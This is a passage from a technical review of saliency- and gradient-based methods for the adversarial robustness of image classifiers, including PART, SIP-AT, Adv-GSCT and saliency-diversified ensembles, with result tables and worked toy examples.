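The full method reached 90.6% clean accuracy and 54.7% under AutoAttack at 8/255, against 87.3% and 44.0% for PGD training. Sarkar and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method:

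| Version | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained teacher | 87.25 | 45.90 |
| Student after the first phase | 88.7 | 47.03 |
| Full method | 90.63 | 59.59 |
| Refinement with the share fixed at 50% | 89.5 | 57.93 |
| Refinement without the first phase's terms | 88.9 | 55.84 |
| Refinement of the teacher itself | 84.47 | 51.10 |
| No discriminator | 87.08 | 54.83 |
| No squared distance | 84.79 | 41.43 |

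Copying the teacher's gradients gives a student barely better than the teacher. The refinement adds more than 12 points, and most of that gain remains when the share is 50% from the start, so shrinking the map gradually is not essential. The squared distance matters more than the discriminator here, the opposite of IGAM's result on CIFAR-100.

It is unclear why refinement helps so much. The formula matches the student's *loss* gradient to the teacher's gradient for the true class's *score*. In a model with two classes whose scores always sum to zero, the two gradients point in opposite directions, because raising the true class's score lowers the loss. Taken literally, the refinement term would then work against the terms from the first phase. Sarkar and colleagues may have ignored the signs in practice, but they don't mention doing so.

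Setting half of a map to zero also makes the target smaller and sparser, which could increase robustness regardless of which pixels remain. Keeping a random half of the teacher's pixels would test whether choosing the important ones makes a difference, but the published ablations do not include this test.

### Aligned gradients without a robust teacher

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, removed both the adversarial examples and the robust teacher. Gradients are "perceptually aligned" if following them changes an image in ways that people recognise, for example by making a car look more like a horse. The loss compares the gradient for every class $j$ with a target $g(x,j)$:

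$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda\sum_{j}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x\Phi^{j}(x),\,g(x,j)\big)\Big).$$

It does not penalize size. The simplest targets are $g(x,j) = r_j - x$, which point from the image $x$ towards a representative $r_j$ of class $j$. The representative is an arbitrary training image from the class, the average of all its training images, or the image's nearest neighbour in the class. A more elaborate target comes from a diffusion model that can estimate how to make a noisy image more likely, either in general or as a member of a given class. Subtracting the general direction from the class-specific one gives the direction that makes the image more typical of that class.

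Ganz and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, which is less easily misled by gradient masking than the PGD tests of JARN and IGAM:

| Training method | Clean | Euclidean budget 0.5 | Per-pixel budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One image per class | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 |
| Class average | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.65 | 42.12 | 7.51 |
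| Diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| PGD training, Euclidean | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| PGD training, per-pixel | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

This is the best evidence that training for aligned gradients can make a network robust without help from a robust classifier. All four targets produce substantial robustness to Euclidean attacks. Against per-pixel attacks, even the best target gives much less robustness than PGD training designed for those attacks, and its clean accuracy is also lower. Raising $\lambda$ increased robustness and, judging by eye, alignment.

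A target made from one arbitrary image per class looks like a faint overlay of two photographs and doesn't indicate which pixels show the object, yet it gives 84% of the diffusion model's robustness to Euclidean attacks. A possible explanation is that $r_j - x$ is the gradient of the score $-\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - r_j\|^2$, which is highest for the class whose representative is nearest. The loss therefore trains the network to behave a little like a simple template matcher, whose scores change smoothly with the image. In that case the robustness comes more from smooth and consistent gradients than from a clear view of the object.

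Results vary across other datasets and architectures. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion targets gave 43.5% at 4/255, compared with 28.3% for PGD training. On CIFAR-100 they gave 8.2% at 8/255, compared with 14.6% for PGD training, and on Tiny ImageNet they gave 5.5%. Against Euclidean attacks, a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached 61.0% with diffusion targets and 43.0% with PGD training. Against per-pixel attacks, it did slightly worse with diffusion targets than with PGD training.

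Ganz and colleagues also added their loss to TRADES, which raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 43.5% to 45.8%. The 43.5% baseline is weak, since Sarkar and colleagues list 53.1% for TRADES on a network of the same size, also under AutoAttack.

### Is a small gradient enough?

The cosine loss ignores gradient size, but training may still have made the gradients smaller. Ganz and colleagues' results rule out a robust teacher as the only cause of the gain, but smaller gradients remain a possible cause because the paper compares accuracies and pictures rather than gradient sizes.

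Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the effect of gradient size by itself. They fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, a vision network with smooth activation functions, on unattacked ImageNet images. They penalized the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient, which is the right measure for attacks that limit the change to each pixel. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the model's accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 56.1% for three-step PGD training. Its accuracy on clean images was slightly higher, at 77.8% compared with 77.2%. Penalizing gradient size alone thus gave 92% of the robustness of adversarial training, with no target map. The gradients also came to resemble the images, so clear maps can be a by-product of small gradients.

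The size of the gradient is also related to the robustness of individual images. In an adversarially trained Swin Transformer, it averaged 11 for images that withstood PGD-10 and 76 for those that did not. Etmann and colleagues had found no such relation between alignment and robustness for individual ImageNet images.

This agrees with Lunk and colleagues' theory that adversarial training in effect penalises large gradients. However, *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) argues that penalising gradient size smooths the model only with respect to a given class label, and so may leave it exposed to fragile features specific to that class.

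Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found evidence that the direction of a model's gradients affects its robustness. They trained networks to concentrate their gradients on the edges in the image, without explicitly penalizing gradient size, and robustness on ImageNet improved markedly. This method doesn't need a robust teacher model. But training can shrink gradients even without a penalty, so this experiment, like that of Ganz and colleagues, doesn't rule out smaller gradients as the cause of the improvement.

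*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, from October 2026, still cites Ganz and colleagues for the claim that alignment makes networks robust. In *DeepDefense*, Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025) went further and aligned the loss gradient with the image itself and with the features in later layers. On CIFAR-10, their small network beat adversarial training by up to 15.2% under APGD, an improved version of PGD included in AutoAttack.

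Their theoretical argument covers only some attacks. If the loss gradient is a multiple of the image, a small change at right angles to the image does not affect the loss. But an attacker can move along the image instead. Suppose the image is $(0.2, 0.1)$ and the loss gradient is $(2, 1)$. Raising both pixels by $\epsilon$ increases the loss by $3\epsilon$, even though the image and gradient are perfectly aligned. Lin and colleagues assume that such changes only strengthen features already present, but under their own alignment condition these changes raise the loss. The alignment also generalized poorly, falling from about 0.94 on the training set to about 0.5 on the test set.

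An experiment could separate the effects of gradient direction and size by training networks to have gradients that point in different directions but have the same size, measured as the sum of absolute values. The target directions could come from a robust teacher's saliency maps, image edges and the arbitrary photographs used by Ganz and colleagues. Noack and colleagues came closest to this, but they measured size differently and did not hold it fixed.

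## What is saliency consensus training?

Saliency consensus training estimates a target saliency map during training and uses a loss term to keep the network's map close to it. Other methods that train a network to produce a particular saliency map usually take the target from elsewhere, such as a robust teacher or a diffusion model. Related methods keep a network's map from changing when an attacker alters the image, or train several networks so that their maps differ.

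### A target that changes during training

Li, Shen and colleagues introduced the method, which they call Adv-GSCT, in *Towards Gradient-Based Saliency Consensus Training for Adversarial Robustness*, published online in June 2022 and in print in 2024. The abstract describes the design but gives no loss functions or accuracy figures.

During training, robust networks gradually form discriminative saliency maps, which highlight the features that identify the class. Li, Shen and colleagues argue that existing methods don't make full use of this "progressive saliency". SAT cannot use it, because Mangla and colleagues give each image a fixed map.

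Adv-GSCT uses the target map as a label for the network's own map, and the loss rewards similarity between the two. Li, Shen and colleagues estimate the target in a worst case, which they describe as containing the least information that is still essential. Such a case might be a photograph of a cat on a sofa, degraded until only the cat's outline still indicates the class. A map for that case would highlight the outline, and the consensus term would then push the network to rely on the outline in the intact photograph too. The abstract gives object edges as an example of the features the network should rely on, but it does not specify how the worst case is constructed.

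The target must also remain discriminative. Early in training, a network's gradients are mostly noise, and training the network to match that noise would not help. Li, Shen and colleagues therefore construct a "pseudo-input" that incorporates the importance of each feature, and feed it into the network when they estimate the target.

Adv-GSCT does not generate adversarial perturbations over many steps, as PGD training does. That leaves open whether it uses a single attack step.

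Earlier methods also use a target that changes with the network, but they work on predictions instead of maps. *Robust Alignment* describes one that keeps a running combination of the network's past predictions for each adversarial example and penalises departures from it. This is meant to prevent overconfidence, but such consistency terms usually reduce clean accuracy further. Li, Shen and colleagues report superior performance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but their abstract doesn't give the attacks, budgets or clean accuracy, so it is unclear from the abstract whether Adv-GSCT avoids this loss of accuracy.

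### Agreement alone does not make a network robust

A network can have perfectly consistent maps and still be fragile. The two-pixel model with the score $3a - b$ has the map $(3, -1)$ for every image, so a loss that compares its maps for two versions of an image is always zero. An attacker still needs a budget of only 0.125 to change the label of the image $(0.2, 0.1)$.

If the maps for a clean and an altered image agree, the score changes at a similar rate at both points. Comparing them is useful because the gradient can be small at the clean image but large nearby. Suppose that changing a pixel by $t$ gives the true class a lead of $0.5 - 50t^2$. At $t = 0$ the gradient is zero, so the pixel seems not to matter. At $t = 0.1$ the lead is zero and the gradient is $-10$. A consistency term would penalise this difference, while a penalty on the clean gradient alone would not.

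Consistency therefore complements a constraint on what the map looks like or how large it is. In Adv-GSCT, that constraint has to come from the discriminative target. If the target is another gradient of the same network, the network could also satisfy the consensus term by making both maps equally uninformative.

### Giving the true class's gradient more weight

*Revisiting Gradient Regularization* (2023), a later paper by the same group, examines penalties on the size of a network's gradients. These penalties shrink the Jacobian, a table containing the gradient of every class output. For CIFAR-10, the table has 10 rows, one per class, and 3,072 columns, one per colour value. A smaller Jacobian should make predictions more stable, but networks trained this way had previously been much less robust than PGD-trained ones.

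The paper argues that the resulting gradient maps have no "content hierarchy", meaning that they don't distinguish the important parts of the image from the rest. To fix this, it proposes saliency-aware gradient regularization (SAGR). SAGR treats the wrong classes' gradients as responses to distractions such as the background, and suppresses them more strongly so that the true class's gradient dominates. According to the abstract, this makes networks more robust and their maps sharper.

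A saliency map could also become sharper without any change in robustness. Suppose a network has one pixel and two classes, and brightening the pixel raises the true class's lead at a rate of 4. If the developer penalises the squares of both class gradients equally, gradients of 2 and $-2$ produce this rate with the smallest penalty. If the wrong class's square counts three times as much, the penalty is smallest with gradients of 3 and $-1$. The true class's gradient has grown by half, but the lead still changes at a rate of 4, so an attack works as well as before. This applies when the penalty uses class scores before they are converted to probabilities, and it is another consequence of the freedom that Srinivas and Fleuret described.

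Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' comparison of activation functions suggests a different diagnosis. The table shows their ResNet-50 results on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, with GeLU as the smooth alternative to ReLU.

| Training method | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-size penalty | ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Gradient-size penalty | GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% |
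| PGD-3 training | ReLU | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| PGD-3 training | GeLU | 59.3% | 32.6% |

Changing the activation function closes almost the entire gap without using any information about saliency. The saliency maps of smooth networks also have the structure that SAGR is meant to supply. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the correlation between the strength of a Swin Transformer's saliency map and the edges in the image. It was $-0.45$ for an ordinary network and $+0.56$ for both a PGD-trained network and one trained with the plain penalty. A network trained to follow edges had a slightly higher correlation, $+0.61$, but its robust accuracy was only 35.0%, compared with 51.6% for the plain penalty.

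In 2017, *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* found that adversarial examples made to fool gradient-penalised networks also fooled people, which suggests that those gradients had some meaningful content. The missing hierarchy may therefore result from a penalty that ReLU networks cannot fit properly, rather than explain why they lack robustness.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried an unequal penalty. The PGD-trained network's gradients had more values near zero than the penalised network's, mostly in the green colour channel, so the researchers doubled the penalty on green. Clean accuracy fell from 77.7% to 77.4% and robust accuracy from 51.7% to 51.4%. Copying a visible property of a robust network's gradients therefore doesn't always help.

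*Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (2022) also combines a Jacobian penalty with saliency information. Because plain gradient maps are often poor, it measures saliency by perturbing the input and uses a generative adversarial network to make the map look like the real image.

### Keeping attention in place during an attack

In *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Feature Matching*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2020) enforced agreement between a clean image and its attacked copy. They had noticed that attacks move a network's class heatmaps. In one example, a PGD attack at 8/255 made a network label a barracouta as a sea snake, and the heatmap shifted from the fish to other objects. In another, the heatmap for a green lizard spread into the background, and the network labeled it a common newt.

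Their training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} + \lambda_1\,\frac{1}{N}\big\|A(x)-A(x+\delta^*)\big\|_2^2 + \lambda_2\Big(\|A(x)\|_2+\|A(x+\delta^*)\|_2\Big).$$

Here $\delta^*$ is a PGD-7 perturbation, and $A$ is a heatmap for the true class with $N$ entries, computed at the last convolutional layer much as in Grad-CAM. The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}$, comes from adversarial logit pairing, an earlier method that adds a penalty when the class scores for the clean and attacked images differ. The second term penalises changes in the heatmap, and the third keeps both heatmaps small. (The printed definition of the heatmap adds up average gradients without multiplying them by the feature maps. This would give a single number instead of a map, so it is probably a misprint.)

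The loss compares heatmaps without rescaling them, so a network can also reduce the second term by shrinking their values. If an entry is 0.8 for the clean image and 0.6 for the attacked one, the squared difference is 0.04. Halving both entries reduces it to 0.01, although the attack still changes the entry by the same proportion. The third term encourages this shrinkage. Li, Feng and colleagues tested different layers, features and values of $\lambda_1$, but did not report results without the third term.

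The tests used a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with seven attack steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. The attacker knew the network's weights and could aim for any wrong label. Saliency consensus training reached a robust accuracy of 55.74% under PGD-7, 52.95% under PGD-20 and 51.54% under a 30-step C&W attack, which uses a different loss from PGD. Under PGD-20, PGD training reached 45.87% and logit pairing 46.28%. Logit pairing alone therefore added 0.4 points to PGD training's accuracy, while the full method added 7.1.

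The headline figure of 55.74% comes from the shortest of these three attacks, so it should not be compared with PGD-20 scores. For PGD-7, Mądry and colleagues reported 50.0%, so the lead is 5.7 points. Li, Feng and colleagues also state that they compared all models on only the first 1,000 test images. Accuracy on 1,000 images is always a multiple of 0.1%, so 55.74% cannot be the score from one pass over that set. If they did use 1,000 images, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and a lead of 7 points is still unlikely to be due to chance.

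The improvement persisted with up to 100 PGD steps, which makes it more credible than if only short attacks had been tested. But none of the attacks was gradient-free, so gradient masking remains possible. Plots of the loss around two test images showed a flatter surface than for PGD training, but masking can also make a surface look flat. Raising $\lambda_1$ increased robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, and Li, Feng and colleagues recommend a value of 10 as a compromise. Their method also performed best on CIFAR-100. They did not test it on ImageNet because adversarial training on that dataset required too much compute.

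This method requires repeated attacks, which Adv-GSCT avoids. It also compares the network's heatmap for a clean image with its heatmap under a specific attack, whereas the target in Adv-GSCT is meant to be discriminative in its own right. If the clean image's heatmap highlights the sofa behind the cat, the consistency term rewards the network for still highlighting the sofa under attack.

*Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation* (2018) had already studied the link between attacks and shifts in attention. It found that many defences tend to preserve or correct a network's attention, and proposed adding an attention term to existing attacks. *Can't Fool Me* (2021) applied a similar consistency loss to video transformers, where an attention map records how much the network uses each part of the sequence when processing another. Chen and colleagues'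 explanation-guided adversarial training also has a consistency term.

### Ensembles whose maps disagree

An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks. If all the members have similar weaknesses, an attack on one will often fool the others. Bogun, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries*, therefore trained the members to have different saliency maps. They add the following term to the members' classification losses:

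$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SMD}} = \log\sum_{m<l}\exp\!\left(\frac{s_m\cdot s_l}{\|s_m\|_2\,\|s_l\|_2}\right)$$

The map $s_m$ is the gradient of member $m$'s output for the true class. The fraction is the cosine between two members' maps, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and $-1$ when they are opposite. The exponential gives the most similar pair the most influence. With three members and cosines of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the first pair gets 53% of the weight and the other two pairs get 24% each.

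An earlier method, GAL, uses the same formula with loss gradients. Bogun and colleagues say their version is independent of the loss and places less emphasis on wrong classes, but whether it differs from GAL depends on what they mean by a network's output. If the output is the probability $p$ of the true class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is $-\nabla_x p/p$. This points opposite to the saliency map, but the sign cancels when members are compared, so the two methods would be identical. If the output is the score before conversion to a probability, the methods differ, but each member could then satisfy the term by adding its own function of the input to all of its class scores, which would make the maps disagree without changing the members' weaknesses.

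The table shows robust accuracy on MNIST, in percent, under a ten-step PGD attack on the whole ensemble with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. DVERGE, another earlier method, trains each member on adversarial images made from the others.

| Members | Ordinary ensemble | GAL | DVERGE | Saliency term | Saliency term with DVERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 14.4 | 10.6 | 21.4 | 54.7 |
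| 5 | 5.6 | 20.4 | 18.9 | 24.8 | 27.4 |
| 8 | 5.7 | 18.1 | 27.5 | 21.9 | 31.4 |

All of these methods beat an ordinary ensemble, but their ranking is uncertain. Over five training runs of three-member ensembles, the standard deviation was 14.0 points for the saliency term and 10.9 for GAL, both larger than the 7-point difference between the two methods. In related tests, Bogun and colleagues traced the large variation to a single run that scored far above the others. The combination's 54.7% also looks unusually high, since ensembles with more members scored about half that.

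On CIFAR-10, three members with the saliency term scored 2.3%, against 1.0% for an ordinary ensemble. With five or eight members, the term did not help. Scores near zero are unsurprising at a budget of 0.3, which is about 77/255, almost ten times the usual 8/255. The smallest budget tested was 0.05, or about 13/255, so these experiments do not show how the method performs on CIFAR-10 under standard conditions.

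Part of the apparent robustness may come from gradients that cancel out. When the ensemble averages the outputs that the maps describe, the attacker follows the average of the members' maps. If three maps have equal length and are at right angles, their average is 58% as long as each of them. If the cosine between each pair is $-1/2$, the lowest value that all three pairs can share, the average is zero. A small average can mean that the ensemble is harder to fool, or that the gradient gives the attacker no useful direction at the starting point. On MNIST, the three-member ensemble scored 70.7% under a one-step attack and 21.4% under ten steps. Tests with more steps and gradient-free attacks would show how much of the remaining 21.4% is real robustness.

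Bogun and colleagues also trained MNIST ensembles on adversarial examples made from other, fixed ensembles. Adding the saliency term, which encourages disagreement between members, raised accuracy from 3.4% to 44.6% under direct PGD attacks but lowered it from 92.1% to 85.5% under attacks transferred from another ensemble.

### Why both aims can be reasonable

Consistency training compares one network's saliency maps for different versions of an image, while diversity training compares the maps that several networks produce for the same version. A developer can pursue both at once. For example, one network in an ensemble might recognise a cat by its ears and another by its tail, and each could keep relying on its own feature when an attacker alters the photograph.

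The two-pixel example shows how this can help. Suppose one member has the score $3a - b$ and another has $a + 3b$. Both give the image $(0.2, 0.1)$ a score of 0.5, and an attacker needs a budget of 0.125 to fool either one. Their maps, $(3, -1)$ and $(1, 3)$, are at right angles, and because the members are linear, the maps stay the same when the attacker changes the image. The best attack on the first member moves the image to $(0.075, 0.225)$. This lowers the first member's score to zero but raises the other's to 0.75.

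The average of the two scores is $2a + b$, which is also 0.5 for the original image. Fooling the average takes a budget of $0.5/3$, or about 0.167, if pixel values can go below zero. That budget is a third larger than the one needed to fool either member. The ensemble is still linear, though, and an attacker who targets it directly will succeed. Two copies of the first member would also have perfectly consistent maps, but their average would be no more robust than one copy.

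The aims conflict when an image has too few reliable features to divide among the members. In the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues, a robust network relies on the one strong feature, so two robust members would have nearly the same map. Making their maps differ would push at least one member towards the weak features. The same could happen if a consensus term pulled every member towards the same object edges while a diversity term pushed their maps apart.

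## Should training attacks hit the important pixels or spare them?

Two methods use a saliency map to limit the attack in PGD training, without changing the loss. Pixel-reweighted adversarial training (PART) keeps the full budget on important pixels and lowers it slightly everywhere else. Salient information preserving adversarial training (SIP-AT) instead forbids any change to the important pixels and keeps the full budget on the rest. Both usually raise clean accuracy, probably because both weaken the training attack.

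### PART lowers the budget on unimportant pixels

In *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) first ran an experiment without a saliency map. They divided each CIFAR-10 image into four quadrants and trained two ResNet-18 networks with a perturbation budget of 6/255 in one quadrant and 12/255 in the other three. The network with the smaller budget in the bottom right reached 76.77% accuracy on clean images and 46.75% under the PGD-20 attack, while the one with the smaller budget in the upper left reached 78.00% and 47.69%.

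The total budget was the same, so where it was placed made a difference of about one point. But the same quadrant got the smaller budget in every image, whatever the image showed, so the experiment doesn't show that important pixels should get the larger budget.

PART chooses the pixels separately for each image. It computes a Grad-CAM heatmap from the network in training, enlarges it to the size of the image and rescales it so that highlighted pixels have a weight $\omega_i$ above 1. The mask is

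$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \omega_i > 1 \\ \epsilon_{\text{low}}/\epsilon & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and PART multiplies the perturbation by this mask at every PGD step. By default, $\epsilon_{\text{low}} = \epsilon - 1/255$. With the usual budget of 8/255, unimportant pixels can thus change by up to 7/255, and their mask value is 0.875. Because an untrained network can't tell which pixels matter, the first 20 of the 80 epochs use ordinary PGD training.

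The pseudocode in the appendix reverses the condition, so it lowers the budget where $\omega_i$ is above 1. Code that followed it would implement a mild version of SIP-AT. The reversal is probably a misprint, because it contradicts both the formula in the main text and the method's stated aim.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also analyse a linear model with two pixels and a squared loss. They derive a solution in which one pixel changes by its full budget and the other by an amount that depends on that budget. But this solution makes the model's output equal the label, so the loss is zero. An attacker wants the highest loss, which a linear model always reaches when both pixels change by their full budgets. The analysis therefore gives no reason to prefer PART's allocation, and the support for it comes from experiments.

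### PART's results

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, with AutoAttack at 8/255. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. MART is a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently. The networks were a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and a WideResNet-34-10 for Tiny ImageNet.

| Dataset | Base method | Clean, base | Clean, with PART | AutoAttack, base | AutoAttack, with PART |
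|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 82.58 | 83.42 | 41.63 | 41.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 78.16 | 79.36 | 45.05 | 45.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 76.82 | 78.67 | 45.10 | 45.19 |
| SVHN | PGD | 91.06 | 93.14 | 45.48 | 45.67 |
| SVHN | TRADES | 88.91 | 91.35 | 52.21 | 53.07 |
| SVHN | MART | 89.76 | 91.42 | 49.10 | 49.92 |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD | 43.51 | 44.87 | 10.53 | 10.76 |
| Tiny ImageNet | TRADES | 43.05 | 44.31 | 12.55 | 12.84 |
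| Tiny ImageNet | MART | 42.68 | 43.75 | 13.42 | 13.68 |

Clean accuracy rises by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Robust accuracy also rises in all nine comparisons, but by less than a point, and several gains are no larger than the variation between runs. The clearest gain on CIFAR-10 is 0.9 points, with TRADES.

Precise maps don't seem to matter much. Two other methods for computing the heatmap gave practically the same clean accuracy as Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10. Updating the masks every ten epochs instead of every epoch raised clean accuracy further and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack in all nine comparisons. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, for example, clean accuracy became 83.77% and accuracy under AutoAttack became 41.41%. An outdated mask sometimes lowers the budget on pixels that have become important, which makes the attack a little weaker, so we would expect these changes if PART works by weakening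 the attack.

Lowering $\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ from 7/255 towards 4/255 had a similar effect, with more clean accuracy and slightly less robustness.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack that uses PART's own masks, with a budget of 12/255 on important pixels and 8/255 elsewhere. After 100 attack steps, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 36.72% with PGD training and 36.84% with PART. Adding PART raised accuracy from 43.08% to 43.61% with TRADES and from 43.96% to 44.35% with MART. The attack is stronger mainly because its budget is larger. A network trained with PART doesn't use masks after training, so ordinary attacks already have access to everything it computes. The AutoAttack results are therefore the better test.

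### SIP-AT spares the salient pixels

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) starts from the idea that adversarial training destroys features that are useful but fragile. For instance, the fine texture of a bird's feathers might identify its species, but an attacker can easily alter it.

In a problem with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average. The feature is robust if it stays useful when the attacker picks the worst allowed change to each image:

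$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes. SIP-AT replaces it with a smaller set that leaves salient pixels unchanged. Suppose $y f(x)$ averages 0.3 for the feather texture, and an attack on the whole image lowers it to −0.2. PGD training teaches the network to ignore this feature. If the attack can't change the bird's pixels, the average stays at 0.3 and the network can learn the texture.

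This explains why clean accuracy should rise, but the same reasoning applies to any smaller set of allowed changes, including a lower budget on every pixel. Saliency matters only if the fragile features worth keeping are concentrated in the salient pixels. Learning those features also makes the network more vulnerable, because a real attacker can change the bird.

The map $M$ can come from a person or from another network. For computed maps, Redgrave and Czajka take the gradient of a PGD-trained teacher and mark the fewest colour values whose absolute gradients add up to at least half of the total. SIP-AT then multiplies an ordinary PGD perturbation by $1 - M$, which sets the change to zero wherever $M = 1$.

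Their diagram of the method shows this multiplication after the attack finishes. If the code works the same way, the attack is weaker than the strongest possible attack on the remaining pixels, because the later PGD steps depend on changes that the mask then removes.

An earlier method also steers the attack away from what distinguishes a class. Lee, Lee and Lee (2020), in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training*, encourage changes to pixels that all classes share. They argue that ordinary training attacks can change what an image shows and so give the network ambiguous examples. They report better robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

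### One step on a four-pixel image

Suppose an image has four pixels, each with value 0.5, and a linear model gives it a cat score of $4a - 3b + 2c - d$, which is 1. The absolute weights sum to 10. Pixel $a$ contributes 4 of this total, and $a$ and $b$ together contribute 7, so SIP-AT's rule marks these two as salient. Assume PART's heatmap highlights the same two. The table shows one PGD step of size 8/255 against the cat score, in units of 1/255.

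| | PGD | PART | SIP-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to $a$ | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Change to $b$ | +8 | +8 | 0 |
| Change to $c$ | −8 | −7 | −8 |
| Change to $d$ | +8 | +7 | +8 |
| Fall in the cat score | 80 | 77 | 24 |

Both masks weaken the attack, but SIP-AT's weakens it much more. PART's step does as much damage as a step with a uniform budget of 7.7/255, while SIP-AT's does only as much as one with a uniform budget of 2.4/255.

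In a linear model, a computed map always greatly reduces the attack's damage, because the pixels it spares account for at least half of the total gradient magnitude, though they may be a small part of the image. If gradient values followed a normal distribution, the largest 24% by magnitude would account for half of the total, so SIP-AT would halve the damage while leaving three quarters of the image open to attack. The reduction is smaller when the student's gradient differs from the teacher's.

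### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Redgrave and Czajka trained every network five times and tested it with AutoAttack at four budgets, with no restriction on which pixels the attack could change. They also ran PART and friendly adversarial training, which stops the attack on an image soon after the model misclassifies it. These are the CIFAR-10 results, in percent:

| Network | Training method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
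|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 74.39 | 68.33 | 62.14 | 49.59 | 28.40 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 75.52 | 69.01 | 62.09 | 48.47 | 25.14 |
| ResNet-18 | Friendly | 79.54 | 72.79 | 65.25 | 49.88 | 22.97 |
| ResNet-18 | PART | 79.99 | 75.34 | 70.33 | 58.80 | 34.89 |
| ResNet-18 | SIP-AT | 82.34 | 77.69 | 72.40 | 60.15 | 35.10 |
| WideResNet-34 | PGD | 83.85 | 80.07 | 75.96 | 66.31 | 45.52 |
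| WideResNet-34 | TRADES | 78.43 | 72.21 | 65.32 | 51.00 | 26.74 |
| WideResNet-34 | Friendly | 83.50 | 76.73 | 69.16 | 52.83 | 24.17 |
| WideResNet-34 | PART | 78.48 | 73.88 | 68.73 | 57.21 | 33.84 |
| WideResNet-34 | SIP-AT | 86.07 | 81.26 | 75.73 | 63.04 | 36.50 |

With ResNet-18, SIP-AT beats every other method at every budget. With WideResNet-34, its clean accuracy is 2.2 points higher than that of PGD training, but its accuracy at a budget of 8/255 is 9.0 points lower. Redgrave and Czajka describe SIP-AT's robustness at high budgets as comparable or better, which is true for ResNet-18 but not for WideResNet-34.

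The ResNet-18 results are hard to interpret because the PGD baseline is weak. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained the same architecture with PGD and got 82.58% clean accuracy and 41.63% under AutoAttack, both higher than SIP-AT's results. For a similar WideResNet, *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) lists 86.06% and 46.26% for PGD training, so PGD training can also reach SIP-AT's clean accuracy without SIP-AT's loss of robustness.

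The SIP-AT student also had help that the PGD-trained ResNet-18 did not. Its maps came from a PGD-trained WideResNet-34, a much more robust network.

In these experiments, PART raises accuracy at 8/255 by 6.5 points with ResNet-18 but lowers it by 11.7 points with WideResNet-34. The original PART paper reported changes of less than a point. A mask that lowers the budget by 1/255 for some pixels is unlikely to cause such large changes in both directions, so some of the differences between methods probably come from how well each one suited the training settings.

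On CIFAR-100, SIP-AT's gains in clean accuracy come with a loss of robustness at 8/255 on both networks:

| Network | Training method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 53.98 | 47.05 | 40.75 | 29.83 | 14.76 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 54.76 | 47.30 | 41.20 | 30.63 | 15.54 |
| ResNet-18 | Friendly | 58.27 | 49.94 | 42.00 | 28.75 | 11.70 |
| ResNet-18 | PART | 52.88 | 46.33 | 40.28 | 29.69 | 14.48 |
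| ResNet-18 | SIP-AT | 58.97 | 50.46 | 42.67 | 29.14 | 11.79 |
| WideResNet-34 | PGD | 57.39 | 50.67 | 44.17 | 33.22 | 17.23 |
| WideResNet-34 | TRADES | 58.13 | 50.79 | 44.73 | 33.82 | 18.01 |
| WideResNet-34 | Friendly | 63.02 | 55.12 | 47.47 | 34.10 | 15.49 |
| WideResNet-34 | PART | 51.84 | 45.87 | 40.19 | 30.12 | 14.78 |
| WideResNet-34 | SIP-AT | 63.93 | 55.03 | 46.74 | 32.11 | 13.00 |

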